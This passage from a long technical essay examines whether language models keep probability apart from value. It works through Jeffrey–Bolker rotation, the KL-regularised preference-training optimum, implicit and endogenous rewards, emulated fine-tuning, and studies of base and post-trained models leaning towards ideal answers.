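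Probes on a model trained on the first corpus could recover both the true answer (92% to 100% of the time) and the false one (79% to 96%) just before the model wrote either, whichever agent was "speaking". They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation far less often. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that fit the agent. If large models work this way, fine-tuning for truthfulness would only need to change which answer they output.

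But a truthful persona describes writers. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features these writers share might be superficial, and a model that relies on them would repeat the mistakes that respectable sources share. Unlike real text, the arithmetic corpora also named the agent in every equation and made true and false answers equally hard to compute. The second difference matters because true answers in real text might be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to who wrote them.

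Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested that possibility by leaving authors out. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that perfectly reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution exactly 50% of the probability. Krestnikov compared the correct solution with all the wrong ones his generator could have produced, taken together. If the wrong half of the probability were spread over twelve errors, each would get about 4%, so the correct solution would be far more probable than any single error even if the model had no preference for it.

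When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions a 59% share. Smaller models showed no preference for them. The largest model's share fell to 49% when the errors all followed one false rule. In further tests on models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell to about 43% when wrong answers followed a learnable pattern. Training can therefore depart somewhat from a pure record of frequency even when no author reveals the answer, but it favours regularity, so correct answers lose their advantage when the errors are systematic. Krestnikov tried to show that the models were choosing the shorter description of the data, but these attempts failed and the mechanism remains unknown.

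More recent versions of the persona idea concern character more than truth. Marks, Lindsey and Olah's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, so inferring a speaker's values can help a model predict the text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, taken from base models early in pretraining, still steer the finished post-trained model, which is some evidence that such traits form early. Anthropic's summary of the persona selection model leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals that belong to no simulated character.

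In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting the training data so that "someone claimed x" and "x is true" are different statements, rather than hoping that the model will learn to separate them. The first is usually what a document shows, and the second is a hidden variable that the model must use to explain why people made the claim. "Red is the best color" would enter the data only as something a person said. Demski has agreed that the proposal for labelled data shares a lot with this programme. But Bengio and colleagues trust ordinary pretraining less, since they think that imitating human text plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives. They specify what the rewriting must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm, and they explicitly assume that facts will explain the data better than imitation does.

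### What each view predicts

The faithful-record and separate-variables views can both be true, since one is about a model's outputs and the other is about how it computes them. Demski even assumes, in describing author vectors, that a model can infer hidden facts about a writer. To get distinct predictions, the table uses a strict form of the faithful-record view, in which a base model learns how often texts occur in each kind of context and has no representation of truth or value beyond that.

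| Point to test | Blend | Faithful record (strict) | Separate variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating probability from value by outputs alone | Impossible with one base model; possible by comparing two suitably trained models | Outputs give text frequencies, and anything more requires knowing why people write | Partly possible, by changing the apparent author or source and comparing the outputs |
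| What base models already favour | Outcomes that people value, across many contexts | Whatever the text over-represents, good or bad | Outcomes that suit the inferred author, changing as the author changes |
| Truth during pretraining | No representation of truth free of value | Probes detect familiar wording and fail on popular misconceptions | A representation forms that also works for popular misconceptions and obscure facts |
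| Value during pretraining | Shares its representation with probability | Only patterns of praise and blame tied to kinds of text | Has its own representation, and steering it leaves factual judgements largely alone |
| Effect of preference training | Begins to separate value from probability | Mixes raters' preferences into the record and worsens calibration | Changes which variables control the output, and leaves most representations in place |
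| Preference data in pretraining | Produces a cleaner separation than adding the data afterwards | Distorts the record from the start, unless labels mark the data | Gives the model another variable to infer, though truth and value would have separated anyway |

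## Whether probability and value can be separated from outputs alone

Decision theorists faced a version of this problem long before language models. They wanted to infer people's beliefs and desires from their choices, which depend on both. On the blend view, a base model's output also depends on both. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, which shouldness comes from, even a complete list of someone's preferences usually fits many combinations of beliefs and desires.

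### Rotating probability into value

Vladimir Nesov, who coined the term shouldness in 2009, noticed that you can mix probability and shouldness without changing any preference. Scott Garrabrant later found a geometric way to show this, and Demski published it in 2018 as "Jeffrey–Bolker rotation". Each event is drawn as an arrow from the origin, with its probability P on the horizontal axis and its shouldness Q on the vertical axis. The arrow's slope is the event's value, V = Q/P, so a better event has a larger slope. If you rotate all the arrows by the same angle, and they all still point to the right, their slopes keep the same order, but every event's probability and value change.

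Demski's example is a traveller at a fork who doesn't know which of two worlds she is in. In the left world, the left path leads to a golden city (worth +1) and the right path to bandit country (−1). In the right world, the right path leads to a pleasant village (+0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). Each combination of path and world has a probability of 1/4. The left path is therefore worth (1 − 0.5)/2 = +0.25 and the right path −0.25, so she should go left. Rotation by an angle θ gives

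$$P' = P\cos\theta - Q\sin\theta, \qquad Q' = P\sin\theta + Q\cos\theta$$

The table shows a rotation of 30°, with the new probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

| Case | P before | V before | P after | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, left world | 0.250 | +1.00 | 0.106 | +3.73 |
| Right path, left world | 0.250 | −1.00 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
| Left path, right world | 0.250 | −0.50 | 0.322 | +0.06 |
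| Right path, right world | 0.250 | +0.50 | 0.178 | +1.51 |

The left path is now worth about 0.97 and the right path about 0.29, so she still goes left. But she used to think that her path had nothing to do with which world she was in, and now she takes going left as 75% evidence for the right world. The gap in value between the two paths has also grown, from 2 to 4 in the left world and from 1 to 1.45 in the right world. (Demski gave the last figure as 0.9, apparently a slip.) The two versions of the traveller would rank all these events and their combinations in the same order, so nobody could tell them apart by their preferences.

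The rotation can't go too far, because probabilities have to stay positive. In this example, any angle below 45° works in either direction. Demski notes that the probabilities become unique only if some events are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad. In *The Logic of Decision*, the slides for a talk, Bolker (1998) called the ordinary kind of uniqueness "classic" and the looser kind that his own theorem allows "weird".

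Nesov's form of the result bears on the blend view. In the Saturday trips example, suppose that a base model has learned the halfway blend of 60% sun, 27% cloud and 13% storms, while a second model has learned the shouldness figures of 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06. Dividing the second set by the first gives 1.17, 0.89 and 0.46. The true values were 1.4, 0.8 and 0.3, so the order is right but the differences are too small. So if the base model were a blend and the shouldness model were accurate, the commenter's proposal to compare two models would still rank outcomes correctly, though it wouldn't reveal how often it storms.

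### What would settle the probabilities

Some theories of choice rule the rotation out. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that preferences satisfying his axioms fit only one set of probabilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the strong assumptions this requires. Savage's theory needs preferences over every possible pairing of states with outcomes, including nonsensical ones such as drinking lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. One of his axioms is also plausible only if the person's acts are independent of the states of the world, and setting up the problem that way requires already knowing something about the person's beliefs.

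Demski admits that the link between the traveller's path and her world is strange, but thinks it is cheating for Savage's axioms to exclude it. The objection seems fair if the aim is to infer beliefs from preferences alone. It's less convincing as a reason to take the rotated beliefs seriously, since most people at a fork in the road know that their choice won't change the map.

One reader raised a different objection, based on the work of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from consistency conditions on beliefs, without mentioning preferences. If probability comes first, we don't need to extract it from choices. Nesov has since conceded part of this. He says that probability and value are mixed when you start with a finished way of making decisions, but that probability is much more separate from value when you start with a world and only a vague idea of how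 to act in it.

Pretraining partly resembles both cases. The loss ties a base model's probabilities to text frequencies rather than to anyone's preferences, much as Jaynes would want, but on the blend view those frequencies already have value mixed in.

The philosopher James Joyce recommends adding conditions on beliefs directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suitable conditions make the probabilities unique again. In the traveller's case, a single belief is enough to do this. If she thinks the left path is equally likely to be in either world, the first and third rows of the table must have equal probabilities. They are 0.106 and 0.322 after the rotation, and no rotation within the permitted range keeps them equal.

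Finance has a practical version of the problem. Suppose a contract sells for $1.50 and pays $100 if a storm destroys the buyer's roof. The probability of that could be 1.5%, or it could be only 1%, with buyers paying extra because money is worth more to them when they have lost a roof. The price fits both explanations, so you need storm records to tell which is right.

### How preference training produces shouldness

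The commenter didn't explain how to train a shouldness model. In theory, preference training with a KL penalty already does it. The objective rewards a model π for answers with a high reward r and penalises it for moving away from the starting model π₀. For a given prompt $x$, consider the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

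Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal model. DPO is a different method for finding the same optimum.

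*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) both build on this formula. It matches the definition of shouldness if P is the starting model's probability and the value V is $e^{r/\beta}$, though neither paper makes this connection. π* is then P × V, divided by a total so that it adds up to 1.

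Suppose someone asks how to fix a dripping tap and the model has three possible answers:

| Answer | Base probability | Weight $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | Trained probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Call a plumber" | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.375 | −0.47 |
| A short tip | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.375 | +0.22 |
| Full instructions | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.250 | +0.92 |

The products add up to 1.6, so dividing each by 1.6 gives the trained probabilities. Raters like the full instructions best, yet the trained model gives them the lowest probability because their base probability was so low. The last column is the implicit reward, which is the logarithm of the ratio of trained to base probability. It rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, from each row to the next, correctly reflecting that each answer has twice the weight of the one before. You can calculate it without access to the reward model.

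The exponential also makes every utility positive, as shouldness requires. Adding a constant to all the rewards no longer changes the result, because the constant cancels when you divide by Z. But the result still depends on the scale chosen through β. If developers halve β, the weights become 1, 4 and 16 and the trained probabilities become 0.18, 0.35 and 0.47, even though the raters' judgments haven't changed.

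In this formula, P is the probability of a piece of text, and V is how much raters like that text as an answer. So a trained model's shouldness is about what to say. A rater may well prefer an answer that honestly predicts a storm, but the implicit reward for that answer doesn't measure whether she wants a storm.

An implicit reward also exists even when nobody trained the model with a reward. Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, you can treat any language model as a reward-trained version of any other, and they use this to compare Llama with Gemma, two separately developed model families. If someone trains a base model further on legal contracts, the implicit reward will strongly favour "hereinafter", but this doesn't show that anyone values the word.

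### Subtracting models in practice

Mitchell and colleagues used these differences to generate text, in a method they called emulated fine-tuning. For instance, they took the log-probabilities of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and added the difference between those of the 7-billion-parameter chat and base models. This approximates a large chat model without fine-tuning the large base model.

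One example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two cities. The small chat model favors a place, as the question requires, but doesn't identify the right one. The large base model gives the right city more probability than the wrong one, but it also gives probability to answers that don't fit the question. Adding the difference between the small models' log-probabilities (chat minus base) to the large base model's log-probabilities produces the right city.

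Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on three families of models with 256 prompts from each of two datasets. Combining a large base model with the changes from small-scale fine-tuning gave nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that separates the small fine-tuned model from the large one. Combining a small base model with the changes from large-scale fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness instead. This suggests that facts come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly changes how the model answers. The measurements are rough because GPT-4 graded the answers, and it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. When they checked 30 of the disagreements carefully, though, GPT-4 was right in 77% of them. Two of the three families were fine-tuned on example conversations rather than preferences, so their "reward" is whatever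 those examples changed.

Implicit rewards can also be combined. Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to train one small model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then mixed the two log-probability differences in varying proportions. The answers shifted smoothly between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. This is good evidence that a difference of log-probabilities can isolate a value that training has added.

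The expected trouble with very improbable text does appear. If a token has a probability of $10^{-12}$ in one model and $10^{-9}$ in the other, its log-ratio is 6.9, far above the 1.1 for a word that rises from 10% to 30%. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the size-related part of the correction for unlikely tokens. The mildest version reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stronger versions raised them to about 0.35. Christian and colleagues instead multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

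$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The junk token's score falls to about 0.000000003, and the ordinary word's is 0.22. To test the formula, a post-trained Gemma model was further trained to favour ten words associated with authority, and this score recovered those words better than the alternatives did. But a common word with a small gain can now outrank a rare word with a large one, so the score again mixes probability and value, which the subtraction was meant to separate.

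Wording also causes errors. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which add a small scoring layer to a language model's internal activations. The implicit models tended to generalise worse, especially on unfamiliar data. Razin and colleagues concluded that this was because they relied more on superficial features of the tokens. This makes sense, since two wordings of the same answer can have very different log-probabilities. An explicit model can base its score on the activations, where the meaning may be easier to read.

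### What the subtraction leaves out

Even perfect subtraction recovers only what the second stage of training added. Suppose a base model continues football reports, and half of the penalty kicks in its continuations go in. Players may really score half the time, with writers equally likely to report any given goal or miss. Or players may score 80% of the time, with writers four times as likely to report a given miss as a given goal. Multiplying each frequency by its reporting weight gives 0.8 × 1 for goals and 0.2 × 4 for misses, so the output is again half and half. For any true frequencies above zero, some set of weights produces the same output.

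Suppose that raters prefer reports in which the team scores, and preference training gives goals three times the weight of misses. In the trained model's reports, 75% of penalties go in. The implicit reward for a goal over a miss is ln 3, or about 1.1, under either account of the base model. If the second account is true, the writers' fourfold emphasis on misses is still in the base model, and the subtraction cancels it. The rate in the trained model's reports also happens to be much closer to the true rate of 80% than the base model's was, though the raters were only expressing a liking for goals.

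League records would settle the matter by giving the true scoring rate. If they show that players score 80% of penalties, you can divide the base model's figures by the true ones and find that writers give misses four times the weight. You still wouldn't know why, because the ratio would be the same whether misses are surprising, dramatic, or pleasing to the other team's fans.

The records might come from the model itself. As with plane crashes, a base model may give the right rate when it completes a sentence of statistics and the wrong one in its match reports, and comparing the two would reveal the slant. So we can't conclude that one base model's outputs can never separate frequency from emphasis. But someone has to decide that the statistics are accurate and the match reports are slanted. This decision plays the same role as the traveller's belief that her path doesn't affect the world.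 It is easy for football but much harder for subjects on which every source has a stake in the answer.

### Reading a reward out of a single base model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a powerful general reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring, from an expert's behaviour, the reward the expert is pursuing. They treat the people who wrote the training text as the experts and each token as an action.

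The important assumption is that writers produce a text more often the higher its reward, with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where α is a constant. The reward of a complete answer is then

$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(y \mid x) + F(x)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model and $F(x)$ depends only on the prompt. So of two answers to the same prompt, the one that the model is more likely to write always has the higher reward. Li and colleagues accept this, and explain that frequent responses in the training data will get higher rewards.

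This is the formula for preference training again, with a starting model that gives every string the same probability. Under this assumption, all differences in frequency therefore come from differences in value, so a popular misconception would get a higher reward than an unfamiliar truth. The assumption avoids the penalty-kick problem by giving goals and misses equal rewards, regardless of the league records.

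Li and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so even perfect knowledge of how the experts act wouldn't reveal the true one. They prove only that, when comparing answers, the preferences implied by their reward differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token. With $\alpha = 1$ and an answer of 100 tokens, an error of 0.02 makes this limit equal to 1, which is the largest difference possible, so the result guarantees nothing. The result also holds only if the assumption about writers is correct.

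*LC-ERD* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the reward in a model's logits is unique. It reaches this result by making a similar assumption about writers and choosing the smallest reward that fits the data. Many other rewards also fit, and there's no particular reason to think human writers had the smallest one in mind.

Li and colleagues used the endogenous reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the paper's example, the original model switches to Python code with made-up output, while the trained model gives a short, correct solution. The reward could produce this improvement without measuring anything people value, because rewarding a model for its own log-probability makes its likely answers even more likely. With α and β both equal to 1, the model that maximises the objective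 squares the original probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This helps in mathematics, where a model's most likely answer is often correct.

The same concentration does harm where there is no single right answer. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for their confidence on open-ended writing tasks. The models collapsed towards highly probable text that was less varied and had less meaningful content. The researchers got better results by using the difference between a specialist model and a general one, with a correction that depends on the probability. This method is much closer to the two-model proposal than to reading a reward from one model.

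Li and colleagues also tested their reward on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. It was right 70.2% of the time, and the best preference-trained reward model in their comparison was right 70.1%. But they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, including preference training. The log-probabilities of such a model contain both the raters' rewards and the base model's log-probabilities, by the formula for π*. We therefore can't tell from this result how much of the reward was there after pretraining.

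Accuracy also varied widely by category. It was 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would score 50%. On the benchmark's hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more polished style, accuracy was 49.4%, and most of the trained reward models did no better. Asking the same Qwen model whether an answer was good, and reading the probability of "yes", gave 57.8% on those pairs. The model's judgement of an answer was therefore a somewhat better guide to quality on the hard pairs than its probability of writing that answer.

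## Whether base models already lean towards what people value

Psychologists have found that people mix what is common with what is good when they give the first answer that comes to mind. If the people who wrote a base model's training text did the same, the model could produce this mix by copying them. Other researchers have since put similar questions to language models, including some base models.

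### What comes to people's minds

Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third guessed the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave a normal amount. For television, the average was put at four hours and the normal amount at about three. For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal.

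Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2020), in *What Comes to Mind?*, found a similar mixture when they asked people for the first number that came to mind. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, repeated the study with language models and reprinted the human results for 39 quantities. For television, people guessed an average of 3.38 hours and an ideal of 1.63, and the first number that came to mind was 2.87. The first number was on the ideal side of the average for 28 of the 39 quantities. Swearing was an exception, with a guessed average of about nine times a day, an ideal of six and a first number of eleven.

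In another experiment, 1,200 people learned about an invented activity called flubbing. Each participant saw 100 amounts of it, each with a health grade, and then gave the first amount that came to mind. When large or small amounts had the best grades, this number differed clearly from people's estimates of the average. When middling amounts had the best grades, it did not. The formula that fitted the answers best was

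$$P(x) \propto f(x)\, e^{v(x)}$$

where $f(x)$ is how often an amount occurred and $v(x)$ is its value. Each extra unit of value makes an amount about 2.7 times as likely to come to mind. This has the same form as the formula for a preference-trained model, and it matches shouldness if V is $e^{v}$. So for this task, a blend is a good description of what people do. But the participants could also estimate the average when someone asked for it, so their blended answers don't mean that they had lost track of the frequencies.

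The wording of the question also matters. Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz (2025), in *The development of the "first thing that comes to mind"*, had children answer with a slider. Four- and five-year-olds asked for the first answer that came to mind averaged 68 when the ideal was at the high end and 23 when it was at the low end, a gap of 45 points. The gap was only 20 points among children asked for a random example.

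Text is also selective, because people don't write down everything that comes to mind. Gordon and Van Durme call the result reporting bias, and their crash counts show that it can greatly favour bad outcomes. For many of the quantities in these studies, reporting bias and the pull of the ideal should therefore work in opposite directions. For example, a school with almost no bullying is close to the ideal, but newspapers write about the schools where bullying is common. If a base model's answers on such topics were too close to the ideal, that would be good evidence for the blend view, because reporting bias, the best-known slant in text, should push them the other way.

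### GPT-4 and the number three

Sivaprasad and colleagues first tested GPT-4, which had already been through preference training. They asked it about 40 quantities from the human study, using three separate prompts for each. One asked for the average, one for the ideal, and one for the first number that came to mind, with a reminder that there was no correct answer. They ran each prompt ten times and averaged the results. If A is the average, I the ideal and S the first number (the sample), their measure is

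$$\alpha = (A - S) \times \operatorname{sign}(A - I)$$

α is positive when the sample is on the same side of the average as the ideal. For loads of laundry in a week, GPT-4 gave an average of 2.06, an ideal of 3.15 and a sample of 4.10, so α is +2.04. α is positive even if the sample goes past the ideal, as it does here.

GPT-4 answered consistently for 36 of the quantities, and for 24 of these the sample was on the ideal side. Sivaprasad and colleagues give a p-value of 0.033, which is the chance of getting at least 24 if each sample were equally likely to fall on either side. A test that also allowed for a lean away from the ideal would give about 0.065, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The samples themselves are a bigger problem:

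| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First number | Ideal side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television in a day | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Dollars a person cheats on taxes | 508 | 0 | 2.88 | Yes |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | No |
| Computer crashes in a week | 0.55 | 0 | 3.8 | No |

Of the 36 samples, 32 are between 2 and 6. With output randomness turned off, GPT-4 answered 3 for 30 of the 40 quantities. It seems to have defaulted to one number, perhaps because the prompt asked it to be spontaneous, and post-trained models tend to give a narrow range of answers anyway. α counts 3.7 calories a day as a lean towards the ideal, even though it is nowhere near an ideal diet.

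A program that always answered 3 would have scored 26 out of 36, slightly better than GPT-4. It would do well because most of the averages are above 3 and 30 of the 36 ideals are below the average. The other six quantities, such as sleep and exercise, are a better test because leaning towards the ideal means giving a higher number. GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of the average for only two of them. In the human data, seven quantities had an ideal above the average, and people's first numbers were on the ideal side for six. So people probably lean towards the ideal on these questions, but GPT-4's answers are weak evidence that it does.

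### An invented hobby

Sivaprasad and colleagues also adapted the flubbing experiment, which avoids this problem. They told GPT-4 about an invented hobby called glubbing and listed the hours 100 people spent on it, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. They gave each number a grade. In one version, doctors recommended as much glubbing as possible and high numbers had the best grades. In another, doctors warned against long sessions and low numbers had the best grades.

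GPT-4 estimated the average amount of glubbing at about 45, both when more of the hobby was better and when less was better. When asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave answers averaging 46.3 in the first case and 40.3 in the second. When also told to follow the distribution, it gave answers averaging 47.8 and 42.9. Changing the hobby's name or its supposed benefits made little difference. Neither a favourite number nor a general habit of guessing low can explain why GPT-4's answers moved in opposite directions.

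The effect was less consistent in other models. When less glubbing was better, Llama 3 70B's samples averaged 35.4, far below the mean. Samples from Mixtral, another open model, averaged 46.9 against its own estimate of 45.2, a statistically significant difference but in the direction away from the ideal.

The experiment shows how a model uses judgements it has just read, not which values it learned in pretraining. The prompt praises glubbing at length, so a model might reasonably infer that the writer would like a high number. The experiment also counts against the strictest form of the blend view, in which a model cannot separate frequency from value. GPT-4 gave the right average but a slanted sample for the same list of numbers, so it could still work out the frequencies. This doesn't settle the matter for base models, because on the blend view models only begin to separate the two during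 preference training.

GPT-4's ratings of examples show the same ability. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked it to rate descriptions of holidays, teachers, dogs and other things on a scale from 0 to 7. It gave a two-month luxury tour of Europe 0 as an average vacation, 7 as an ideal one and 5.5 as a prototypical one. Its prototypicality rating was closer to the ideal rating than to the average one, but it clearly distinguished the average from the ideal.

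Such a lean could matter in practice. Acting as a doctor, GPT-4 estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms, and 26 of its estimates differed from the average in the direction of the ideal, which usually meant a quicker recovery. But some of these differences are tiny. For several serious illnesses, it gave an average of 12.5 weeks and an estimate of 12, which may only be rounding.

### The same questions for base models

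The later version of this work, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), covers 500 concepts in areas such as health, education and travel. The sample prompt asks for "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day", without the word "average", and no longer mentions what comes to mind. GPT-4's samples were on the ideal side for 304 of 444 usable concepts, or 68%.

The important comparison for what pretraining teaches is between five Llama base models and their post-trained versions. The table shows how often each model's samples were on the ideal side.

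| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

The figures average 62% for the base models and 69% for the post-trained ones, and 50% would mean no lean, so about two-thirds of the lean was present before post-training. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the lean seems to come from pretraining and that RLHF strengthens it. It also tends to be stronger in larger models. But they say its origin needs more work, and *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), their summary of the project, says they have separated pretraining from RLHF "only coarsely".

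This is the most direct evidence for the blend view so far, because it comes from base models and concerns quantities that have real frequencies. However, a model whose samples didn't depend on the ideal at all could produce much the same result. Suppose five people tell 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 lies in a week. The average is 3, but four of the five are below it, so a random pick will be below the average 80% of the time. The ideal number of lies is zero, so each of those picks would count as a lean towards the ideal when measured by α. Many bad habits probably follow this pattern, where most people do them a little and a few do them a lot. For good habits such as reading, the same pattern would push samples away from the ideal. Reporting good and bad habits separately would show how much of the lean this explains. If models leaned upwards on good habits as well as downwards on bad ones, as people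 mostly do, the case for a blend would be much stronger.

The prompts are also questions, so they test what Wagner and Abend call the response distribution rather than ordinary continuations. The people a base model imitates when it answers may give the first number that comes to mind. If so, an accurate record of their answers would include their lean.

The individual figures may also be unreliable, because three pairs of unrelated models have almost identical results. Claude and the post-trained Llama 2 70B, for example, both score 68.8%, with p-values that differ only in the fourth digit. Chance or a clerical error could explain this. The general difference between base and post-trained models is more convincing than any single row, because it goes in the same direction in all five such pairs.

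Finally, these tests take the ideal from the model's own answers, which may not match what people value. For the quantities in the human study, GPT-4 gave an ideal of exactly zero 19 times, while the human average was zero only once. People put the ideal share of high-school students who drink at about 14%, perhaps because they thought zero was unrealistic.

### Freedom or love

Christian and colleagues compared what different models favour, beginning with ten leading reward models, four built on Google's Gemma and six on Meta's Llama. They used 54 prompts, half of them versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. For each reward model, they ranked possible answers by the score it gave them.

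The researchers sorted the answers with a dictionary that psychologists use to study two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". When scoring answers about the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were moderate. Both groups had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama. Llama-based models therefore favour agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones.

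The negative prompts help to rule out word familiarity as the explanation. If the word "freedom" were just more familiar to Llama, it would rank higher as an answer to both questions. Instead, the pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing, and Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than Gemma-based models did. A second dictionary, which sorts moral words into five groups, gave less clear results. The difference between the models reversed as expected for words about care, but it stayed the same across both kinds of prompt for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity. Familiarity explains that result at least as well as value does.

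Christian and colleagues then checked whether the difference existed before any reward model training. They ranked 82 nouns by the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to them, and found the same split in the post-trained and base versions. The test for the full pattern, including the reversal, gave F(1,208) = 58.3 for the post-trained models and 43.2 for the base models. F compares the size of a pattern with the remaining variation, and values this large would almost never arise by chance.

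The second number in the brackets, 208, comes mainly from the number of prompts. Combining 54 prompts, two models and two kinds of word gives 216 measurements, and subtracting eight for the analysis leaves 208. All the prompts are rewordings of the same two questions, so the result shows that these two base models differ reliably across phrasings, but it can't show how base models differ in general.

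The most striking figures come from post-trained models only, which Christian and colleagues compared using the probability-weighted log-ratio described earlier. Between Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, on a prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" was second from the bottom at −0.39, just above the pair of asterisks that marks bold text. The score picks up any difference between two models, including how they format text, as the asterisks show. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap usually grew with size.

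### How much preference data removes the difference

Reward models are supposed to learn from raters, so enough ratings might remove what they inherit from the models they are built on. Christian and colleagues tested this by training reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. Both starting models were post-trained versions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

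In the run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families". After about a third of the training the rankings settled, with part of the gap remaining. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data narrowed the gap further, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly remove this particular difference. The source of the data had little effect on the gap.

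Other reward models kept their differences for longer. One built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. Two existing reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. This may be because their developers had used a method that preserves more of the original model.

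These results complicate the idea of using preference data to separate value from probability. If a reward model keeps some of the leanings of the model it started from, its scores reflect both those leanings and the raters' preferences. In the two-model proposal, a shouldness model trained on those scores would learn the same mixture. Subtracting the probability model wouldn't remove the inherited leanings, because they are part of the reward.

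### A value or a fact about the text

If two base models answer the same question differently, at least one must lean relative to any given standard, such as public opinion or the frequencies in all the text ever written. But each could still match its own training data exactly. If one company's data contained more business advice and political speeches, and the other's contained more family blogs and song lyrics, the first model would name "freedom" more often and the second would name "love" more often, even if both only reproduced the patterns in their data. The models would also give these answers if they had somehow formed such preferences themselves.

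The result also doesn't show that value has distorted a probability, because no event has a true frequency of being the greatest thing ever. People who answer "love" are stating a value, and a model that predicts their answer may be predicting it correctly, which is consistent with all three views. The work on everyday quantities is closer to the question, because the average number of hours people watch television can be measured. But Sivaprasad and colleagues compared the models' samples with the models' own estimates of the average, not with real statistics or with the text.

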